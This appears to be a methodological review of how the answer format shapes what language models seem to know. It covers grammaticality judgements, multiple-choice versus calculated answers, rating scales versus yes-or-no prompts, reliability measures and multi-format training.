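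Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that, as it predicts, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are poorly separated when they are not compared in pairs. An accuracy of 58 to 60 per cent with a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

The other part of the objection still stands. People can judge a sentence on its own, and comparing the probabilities of paired sentences doesn't show that a model can do the same. The two sides were partly measuring different things. The older models had learned to favour correct sentences over incorrect ones, but they could not use this to answer a question about a single sentence.

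### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy introduced the comparison between a model's probabilities and its answers to prompts. In their example, a text begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can check directly whether the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word, or quote the text in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, the two methods would give the same result.

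Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks with six models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt and the task moved further from simple word prediction. They concluded that a failure on a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and suggested treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

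In one of the tasks, however, the two methods were scored differently. For the direct method, the model only had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical twin. For the yes-or-no prompt, it had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the grammatical sentence and a lower one for the twin. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for its twin. It ranks the two correctly but answers yes to both, so it gets half marks. A badly placed cut-point between yes and no therefore lowers the score for the prompt but not for the direct method.

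Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, removed this disadvantage by comparing the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair. They tested open models on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs, and also tried two other methods. One asked which of two sentences, A or B, was acceptable. The other put the line "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and calculated the probability of the whole text. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method got right, averaged over five wordings for methods that used a prompt or an added line. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

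| Method | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, instruct | Qwen2 57B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Probability with the added line | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Choice of A or B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

The same instruct model scored 77 or 89 per cent depending on the method. The higher score is slightly above the 88.6 per cent that people reached by majority vote. Yet using the probability of "Yes" was the worst method for the base version of Llama 3. On a Chinese test, the added line gave the best result for every model, and the probability of "Yes" usually did worse than plain sentence probability.

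On the English test, the probability of "Yes" was better for subject-verb agreement, while the added line was better for quantifiers such as "all" and for sentences that leave words out. Combining the two methods raised Qwen2's score to 90.2 per cent, so each had missed some knowledge that the other detected.

### Do the two methods measure the same knowledge?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared models' answers to prompts with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. It tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight prompts, some showing both sentences in a pair and others only one. Both methods were fairly accurate, but agreement between them was low (Cohen's kappa of about 0.25).

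Two methods can have a low kappa and still agree on most pairs. Suppose each method picks the grammatical sentence in 90 per cent of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 per cent of pairs and kappa would be 0. A kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on 86.5 per cent of pairs, with about a third of each method's errors also made by the other. The low kappa therefore mainly shows that the two methods make errors on different pairs.

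Sentence probabilities were more accurate than prompts for models below 70 billion parameters, but prompts were more accurate for models at or above that size. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that larger and newer models understand the questions better.

The advantage of prompts over sentence probabilities in large models counts against the idea that probabilities measure competence and prompted answers measure performance. If answering a question only made it harder for a model to show what it knows, prompts could match the probabilities but not beat them. Either large models have knowledge about grammar that their sentence probabilities don't reflect, or those probabilities are a noisy measure of what the models know.

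The researchers also tested whether a model's answers are based on its own probabilities. If they were, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The answers did not predict the model's own probabilities any better. They contained real information about grammar, but there was no sign that they reflected special access to the model's own probabilities. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the pairs where the models disagreed.

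### Are probabilities the true knowledge?

The main argument for sentence probabilities is that a model uses them whenever it generates text, and that they don't depend on its ability to interpret a question. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues point out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could not answer questions containing that word, however well it had learned the rules of grammar.

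But probabilities follow usage, which can differ from the rules. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs. Standard Ukrainian has a vocative, a form for addressing someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The researchers calculated each sentence's total probability and an average per token, because every extra token lowers the total. They then asked each model which sentence followed the standard, presenting each pair in both orders.

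| Phenomenon | Total probability | Average per token | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 95.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 77.3% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Vocative | 15.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so 15.3 per cent means that the models systematically favoured the non-standard form. A model with further training in Ukrainian reached 95 per cent on the vocative when sentences were scored by the average per token, so the test can be passed. The other models may not have learned the rule, or they may have learned it but assigned probabilities according to how people often write. Sentence probabilities cannot distinguish these explanations. They are the right measure of whether a model is likely to write "Olezhe", but they are less suitable for testing whether it could correct a pupil's essay.

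Scores based on probabilities also depend on how the probabilities are summarised. In the table, switching from the total to the average per token more than doubled the score for the vocative and lowered the other two.

The prompts had a different weakness. Ten of the 19 models chose the same letter in more than 95 per cent of pairs when the two sentences were swapped. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of such a model measures only its preference for a position, but this goes too far because they averaged the models' preferences over both orders. Suppose that a model favours A by 3 units of log-probability and the standard sentence by 0.5. Its preference for the standard sentence is 3.5 when that sentence is A and −2.5 when it is B, so it chooses A both times. The average is 0.5, which correctly counts as a preference for the standard sentence. Averaging cancels out a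 constant preference for one position, so it can detect some knowledge even in a model that always chooses the same letter.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect grammatical sentences from a model's internal activations. The probe outperformed sentence probabilities on both paired and single sentences, and a probe trained on English also worked for other languages. So a model can contain information about grammar that its sentence probabilities don't fully reveal. But the probe learns from labelled examples, and the model may not use the information that the probe extracts. None of these methods clearly measures what a model really knows.

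### Three formats for the same sentences

In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave ChatGPT 2,355 English sentences in three formats. In the ratio format, it rated each sentence, with no upper limit, relative to a reference sentence with a score of 100 ("Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?"). In the second format, it rated each sentence from 1 to 7. In the third, it chose the more acceptable sentence of a pair. It judged every item 50 times. An earlier study had collected ratings and choices for the same sentences from laypeople.

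The sentences covered 148 grammatical contrasts, each with about eight pairs. Qiu and colleagues counted the contrasts in which ChatGPT preferred the sentences that linguists consider better. The simplest test was whether those sentences had the better average. In a stricter test, they used a mixed-effects model to check whether the preference was consistent enough across sentences to hold for new ones of the same kind.

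| Format | Correlation with ordinary people | Agreement with linguists, averages | Agreement with linguists, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rating | 0.69 | 94% | 73% |
| 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 95% | 75% |
| Forced choice | 0.39 | 90% | 89% |

Forced choice comes last on two measures and first on the third. ChatGPT's forced choices had a low correlation with people's, even though it chose the better sentence 88 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people. With ratings, much of the correlation comes from the large gap between good and bad sentences, which both ChatGPT and people noticed. Forced choice removes that gap, so the correlation depends only on whether they found the same pairs difficult. Most pairs were easy for both, and a few pairs on which they disagreed completely could lower the correlation a lot. For example, more than 90 per cent of people preferred "Who the hell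 asked who out?" to "Who asked who the hell out?", while ChatGPT chose the second more than 90 per cent of the time.

Forced choice does well on the strict check, probably because each choice compares two closely matched sentences. A rating also reflects how natural the rest of the sentence sounds, which adds variation unrelated to the contrast.

Dentella and colleagues tested ChatGPT in the same month as the version used here and found an accuracy of 57 per cent. The format alone can't explain the whole gap between this and 88 per cent, because the sentences were different and theirs included several unusually difficult constructions. But seen separately, the two results would give very different impressions of what ChatGPT knew about English.

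### The format can hide what people know

People's results also depend on the format, which affects any comparison with models. Dentella and others had reported that people were better than models at short comprehension puzzles. In one puzzle, Alice greets her sister, and the question is whether anyone greeted Alice. The expected answer is no, although greetings are usually mutual. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 120 people in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. People who could reread the text while answering were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw the question only after the text disappeared. GPT-4 scored between the two groups, at 81 per cent.

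Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, but it may not be the fairer comparison, since a model can draw on the whole prompt while it answers. Either way, whether people beat GPT-4 depended on whether they could reread, a design detail unrelated to their knowledge of English.

They also found that the wording of a prompt can change the standard a model uses to judge. GPT-4o gave "The student the teacher the school had hired accepted saw Kelly" a 3 out of 7 for grammaticality, but a 7 when it had to answer as professional linguists would. (The sentence is grammatical: the school had hired the teacher, the teacher accepted the student, and the student saw Kelly.) People rated a sentence with the same structure 1.4 on average. A researcher who expected the linguists' answer would have wrongly concluded from the 3 that GPT-4o didn't know the sentence was grammatical.

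A fine scale can also hide a distinction that a few categories reveal. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of event descriptions. For example, baking a cake is probable in an oven, improbable in an airfryer, impossible in a freezer and inconceivable inside a sigh. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from "Extremely unlikely" (0) to "Extremely likely" (100).

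| Type of event | Sorted into the intended category | Average rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People called 83 per cent of the inconceivable events nonsense but only 24 per cent of the impossible ones, a sensitivity of about 1.7, which is more than twice what davinci3 achieved on grammar. The ratings showed no reliable difference between the two types, so someone with only the ratings could have concluded that people do not distinguish them.

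An impossible event has no chance of happening, whether or not we can imagine it, so ratings near 0 were reasonable for both types. Only the categories distinguished the events we can imagine from those we can't. More points on the slider would not have helped, because a continuous scale adds detail only about the quantity it measures.

All five neural models tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, assigned lower probabilities on average to endings that made an event inconceivable than to those that made it impossible. A simpler program based on counts of word sequences did not separate the two types. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not ask the models for ratings, but if a model rated both types at 0, its ratings would mislead us about what it can distinguish, as the people's ratings did.

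### When the options give away the answer

An answer format can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, compared two formats on the same 670 problems in atmospheric science. The model chose from four answers in one format, and in the other it had to write a program to calculate the answer without seeing any options.

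Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores, so they corrected for it. If p is the share of right answers and there are four options,

corrected score = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

GPT-5.5, for example, chose the right option 80.1 per cent of the time, which gives a corrected score of 73.5 per cent. Ran and colleagues also accepted calculated answers within 20 per cent of the correct value. The table includes the four most recent models.

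| Model | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Calculated, within 20% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |

Faulty answer keys caused some of the difference. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, and 19 of those had faulty answers. Without those 19 templates, the difference was 12 to 27 points.

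The models' responses show how the options helped. A model often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes after noting that its result was not on the list. If the right answer is 52, the options are 5, 52, 210 and 900, and the model calculates 37, it will choose 52 and get full marks. The correction for guessing does not remove this advantage, because it assumes random guesses, whereas the model's calculation is accurate enough to eliminate the other options.

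Writing a program is an extra demand, so the second format could have understated what the models knew, as the question about grammar did. Ran and colleagues checked this on another set of 436 problems, where models could either write a program or work out the answer in words. For models that could program well, the results differed by only about 3 points. Having to write a program therefore explains little of the gap for these models, though it may explain more for the weakest ones.

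Some of the help from the options may also be legitimate, because a list of answers can clarify which quantity or unit an ambiguous problem requires. A model that benefits in this way still has to do the calculation. The study does not separate this kind of help from elimination. The lower score is the better guide for someone who needs the model to produce a number without a list of options.

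## How can a study separate the judgement from the format?

A study can partly separate the judgement from the format by having one model judge the same texts in several formats, several times each. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model whether each of 200 comments is toxic (yes or no), and how toxic it is on a scale from 1 to 6 and on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of these three prompts has two versions, one that names the low end first ("no or yes", "from 0 to 100") and one that names the high end first. The model answers every version five times, each time in a new conversation so that it can't copy its earlier answers. This gives 200 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 6,000 answers.

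### The repeat baseline

The table shows the probability that the model gives each answer when the low end of the scale comes first. Five repeats would give only estimates of these probabilities, but the table uses exact values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Comments | Chance of a rating above 50 | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 41 to 50 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
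| 51 to 60 | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| 61 to 70 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 71 to 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| 81 to 100 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| All comments | 200 | 40% | 20% |

If the 1-to-6 ratings, split between 3 and 4, give the same probabilities as the 0-to-100 ratings, split at 50, then the yes-or-no answers differ from both sets of ratings, so the fineness of the scale does not cause the difference.

If a model answers yes to a comment with probability p, two identical runs give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32 per cent when p is 0.2 or 0.8. In each format, p is 0.2 or 0.8 for 40 of the 200 comments and the answers to the rest never vary, so the repeat baseline is 6.4 per cent. In a real study, the researcher would count the pairs of runs that give different answers. For example, if one of five runs gives a yes and four give a no, four of the ten possible pairs differ.

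When one answer comes from the ratings and the other from the yes-or-no prompt, 20 per cent of pairs differ. Subtracting the baseline, as Yorke proposes, leaves an excess of 13.6 percentage points. If p(A) and p(B) are a comment's chances of a positive answer in the two formats, the excess has a simple meaning:

excess = average of (p(A) − p(B))²

The excess is zero if every comment has the same chance of a given answer in both formats, however noisy the answers are. It does not measure the share of comments that changed, because an excess of 13.6 points could mean either that 13.6 per cent of comments reversed completely or that every comment's chance moved by 37 points.

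When a study repeats a prompt, the model has to generate a new answer each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a large study of models as judges in which 99.8 per cent of the repeats at first came back as stored copies of an earlier answer. The models would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for each response.

The researcher should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole comments, because five answers about the same comment are not independent. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between 40 and 20 per cent would be about 15 to 25 points.

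The researcher then repeats the calculations with the high end first. If the share of yes answers rose from 20 to 24 per cent, the order of the options would explain little of the gap. If it rose to 40 per cent while the ratings stayed the same, the gap would appear in only one order. To detect label bias, the study would also need neutral labels or a reversed question.

### Rank correlation and the cut-point

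The two formats in the table never rank two comments in opposite orders, but their rank correlation is at most 0.81. The model never outputs "yes" for 140 of the comments, so these all tie in the yes-or-no format, while their ratings differ in the other format. A rank correlation with yes-or-no answers can therefore be low even when no two comments switch order.

Random variation also lowers the correlation between formats. If r(A,B) is the correlation between single runs in different formats, and r(A,A) and r(B,B) are the correlations between repeats in the same format, an approximate correction is

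corrected correlation = r(A,B) / √(r(A,A) × r(B,B))

Suppose that the 1-to-6 and 0-to-100 ratings correlate at 0.90, and that repeated ratings correlate at 0.92 on the first scale and 0.94 on the second. Correcting for this imperfect reliability raises the correlation between the scales to 0.97, so the comments fall in almost the same order on both.

To test whether a different cut-point explains the gap, the researcher divides the comments in each row of the table evenly between two groups. In the first group, the researcher tries every possible split of the 0-to-100 ratings and keeps the one that best matches the yes-or-no answers, here about 70. In the second group, a split at 70 reduces disagreement between the formats from 20 per cent to the repeat baseline of 6.4 per cent.

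Matching the percentage of yes answers would be a much weaker test than matching the individual answers. If 20 per cent of the answers were yes, the researcher could choose a cutoff that 20 per cent of the ratings exceed. Even if the ratings were unrelated to the answers, that cutoff would probably predict about 20 per cent yes answers in the second group too, but about 32 per cent of the individual predictions would differ from the actual answers.

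### Which claims survive?

| Pattern | Disagreement beyond the repeat baseline | Corrected rank correlation | Effect of a fitted cut-point on new comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, shifted levels | large, mostly in one direction | close to 1 | removes most of the excess |
| Changed order | large, often in both directions | well below 1 | leaves much of the excess |
| Noise only | close to zero | close to 1 | little to remove |

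The invented model ranks comments in the same order in both formats but shifts the level, so the claim that 40 per cent of comments are toxic does not hold in both. A comparison between groups of comments may also fail. Suppose 60 per cent of the comments on one website have a rating of 60, 30 per cent on another have a rating of 90, and all the others have a rating of 0. The first site has twice the second's share of toxic comments with a cut-point of 50 but none with a cut-point of 70, while the second has 30 per cent with either.

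If the order of the comments changes between formats, the researcher can make claims about each format but not about toxicity in general. The comments that moved may show what else the model was judging. For example, it may give comments with swear words high toxicity ratings but answer no when asked whether they are toxic. The percentage of toxic comments may still be the same in both formats, even if different comments are counted as toxic in each.

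If noise is the only effect, averages over enough texts or repeats are still reliable, but a label from a single run is unreliable for borderline comments. Real results will often show more than one of the patterns.

As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, a high threshold and a uniform drop in the judgement itself would look the same. The researcher could state the threshold in the prompt, for example "Answer yes if the toxicity is above 50 out of 100." If the gap disappeared, the model had probably been applying a stricter threshold of its own. If the gap remained, the result would be ambiguous, because models do not reliably apply thresholds given in a prompt.

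### What has to stay the same?

The prompts should differ only in the answers they allow, but changing the format often changes the question. "Is this comment toxic?" requires the model to decide how much toxicity is enough for a yes, a decision it doesn't have to make for "How toxic is this comment?" The researcher can at least use the same definition of toxicity and the same instructions in every prompt.

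Small differences in wording can have large effects. Camuffo and colleagues asked questions about one pair of business descriptions, always with A or B as the answer. Asking which description was better written, instead of which business was more likely to succeed, changed the result by about 13 percentage points. Rearranging a question's clauses, which should have preserved its meaning, changed the result by 8 to 28 points compared with other versions.

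A neutral option should be available in every format or in none. The example uses a 1-to-6 scale because, like yes or no, it has no middle answer. The 0-to-100 scale has one at 50, so the researcher has to forbid that answer or count it as half a yes. Both rating scales should have the same endpoint labels, such as "not at all toxic" and "extremely toxic". Labelling the intermediate points of only one scale would add another difference between the formats.

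The model should also have equal room to reason in each format. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 score a comparison of two business plans 120 times at each of two reasoning settings, and its average rose from 55 out of 100 at the lower setting to 65 at the higher one. In Anand's study, reasoning models returned empty answers when the length limit allowed only enough text for a score. If the software discards unreadable answers and one format produces more of them, the researcher ends up comparing different sets of comments, which is easy to miss. The study should therefore report the share of unusable answers for each format.

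Finally, each prompt should ask for only one judgement. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score a business on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one. For three of the models, most scores differed significantly between the two methods, and GPT-4o's scores for the structure of the summary differed by about 15 points out of 100.

Even a careful study may not isolate the effect of format. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ratings of political conservatism from 1 to 5 with choices between two texts. Differences between the three judging models accounted for 14.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings and 49.7 per cent of the variance in the choices. Messing warns that the question changed along with the format, so the difference between these percentages does not measure the effect of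 format alone.

### A protocol for measuring variation

Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol for researchers who use models to label business texts. It covers five sources of variation:

- an unclear definition of what the model should judge
- the wording and layout of the prompt
- differences between models
- the way software extracts the answer
- the way researchers combine answers and deal with changes in the model or its software

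Researchers first write a rubric with an example for each point on the scale and decide how they will combine the answers. They then choose the number of equivalent wordings (P), repeats of each wording (S) and model families (M). For a single label, the minimum is P = 3, S = 10 and M = 1, and the recommended values are P = 3 to 5, S = 20 and M = 2. For 200 comments, the minimum requires 6,000 answers, as many as in the whole invented study, and the recommended values require 24,000 to 40,000.

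Researchers combine the answers across repeats, then wordings, then models, and report how well the answers agree at each level. If Cohen's kappa between wordings or models falls below 0.4, people should review the labels or the researchers should revise the design. They also rerun a fixed set of test items after every update to check whether the model has changed. When the labels are used in a statistical analysis, experts should also label 5 to 10 per cent of the texts, because even rare errors can distort the result if they are related to the variables under study.

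The protocol needs two changes for a study of formats. Researchers have to add the response format as a fourth factor, because P, S and M do not include it. They also have to leave out a step that Camuffo and colleagues recommend, which is to standardise numerical ratings within each wording before averaging them. Standardising removes any difference in level, which is harmless for a ranking but would hide the shift in the invented example.

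The suggested budgets are rules of thumb, and 20 repeats may be more than most studies need. Messing found that adding repeats barely improved the precision of ideology ratings or safety labels, while adding items helped most. To decide where to focus, Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats (180 answers), which can show the largest source of variation.

### Generalisability theory

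Psychologists and exam designers use generalisability theory to divide the variation in scores between several sources. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to language models, for instance in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which concerns an American exam in Chinese. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives the formulas for prompts, models and repeats. With formats as the only factor besides repeats, they become

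ranking error = V(comment × format) / F + V(random) / (F × R)

level error = ranking error + V(format) / F

where F is the number of formats averaged and R the number of repeats in each. V(format) is the variance from formats that raise or lower all normalised scores alike. V(comment × format) is the variance from formats that affect some comments more than others, and so can change their order. If V(comment) is the true variance between comments, then

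reliability = V(comment) / (V(comment) + error)

The ranking error is appropriate for claims about order or correlation, and the level error for percentages and averages.

Kishore illustrates the method with simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing by language learners. Repeats of the same prompt and model agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of one rating was only 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for levels once the calculation included differences between prompts and models. Five repeats raised the reliability for ranking to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances that produced these figures, so they don't show how real models behave.

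Three formats are too few to estimate how much formats in general differ. In Kishore's example with three models, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Reporting each format's result separately is safer. An average can also be meaningless if the results conflict. When Messing's three models compared pairs of texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text 5 to 15 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55 to 71 per cent, so the average for all three models, 34 per cent, fell outside both ranges.

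Ratings can be highly reliable and still be wrong. Kishore built a preference for long texts into the simulated model scores, and none of the reliability or agreement measures detected it.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying trait have the same chances of each answer, whatever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this definition to personality tests that researchers give to both people and models:

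P(answer given trait and group) = P(answer given trait)

We can treat formats as groups if their scores are on a common scale. Suppose each normalised score equals an intercept, plus a slope times the model's judgement, plus random variation. Metric invariance requires equal slopes across formats, and scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) explains that metric invariance lets researchers compare relationships between variables, but they need scalar invariance to compare averages. If one format raises every score by 0.1, its intercept changes but its slope doesn't, so researchers can still compare correlations across formats but not averages.

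Existing tests mostly compare populations, not formats. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate questionnaire answers from men and women. Requiring equal slopes for both groups barely changed the fit, from 0.954 to 0.953 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.932. The average scores of the simulated men and women may therefore not be comparable.

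Didenko and colleagues cite research comparing people and models on questionnaires that measure a trait with statements in both directions, such as "I am tidy" and "I am messy". People's agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated negatively, as expected (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' agreement correlated positively (+0.61 to +0.81). A study that changed only the scale could miss this tendency to agree with everything, which is another reason to include reversed questions.

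### Training on several formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make the models themselves less sensitive to format. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A question counted as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. They trained models on some of the questions and tested them on others.

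| Model and training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, no extra training | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4-9B, multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| GLM4-9B, 30% of questions in all formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| GLM4-9B, all questions in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| GLM4-32B, no extra training | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
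| GLM4-32B, all questions in all formats | 93.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

The 30 per cent version used the questions where the untrained model was most inconsistent, and the multiple-choice-only training used the same number of examples. Consistency therefore improved because of the variety of formats, and not just the amount of training. But the larger model was more consistent without extra training than the smaller one was with it.

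Even after full training, GLM4-9B failed in at least one format on 79 per cent of the questions it could solve in another. This figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because guessing solves about half of the true-or-false questions, and each lucky guess counts the question as solvable. On an outside test, full training improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format. All the questions were factual, so it is unknown whether similar training would bring a model's ratings and yes-or-no answers closer together.

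### Choosing a format for each question

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to choose between two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions: having the model pick a lettered option, or calculating the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question. Across 22 open models, letters worked better on MMLU (64 against 40 per cent) and probabilities on HellaSwag, a test of completing descriptions of events (71 against 34 per cent).

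When the classifier learned from the format in which each model had done better, accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on three sentence-completion tests, compared with using the better single format for every question. It fell by 1.2 points on MMLU and rose by only 0.07 on a test left out of the training. Rules written by people did worse, lowering accuracy on one science test by 17 points.

The gains may not reflect knowledge that a fixed format had hidden. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the classifier also receives the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to answer A, the classifier could learn to choose the letter format whenever A is correct, and the model's bias would raise its score. The method also needs correct answers for training, so it can't identify the best format for questions of opinion.
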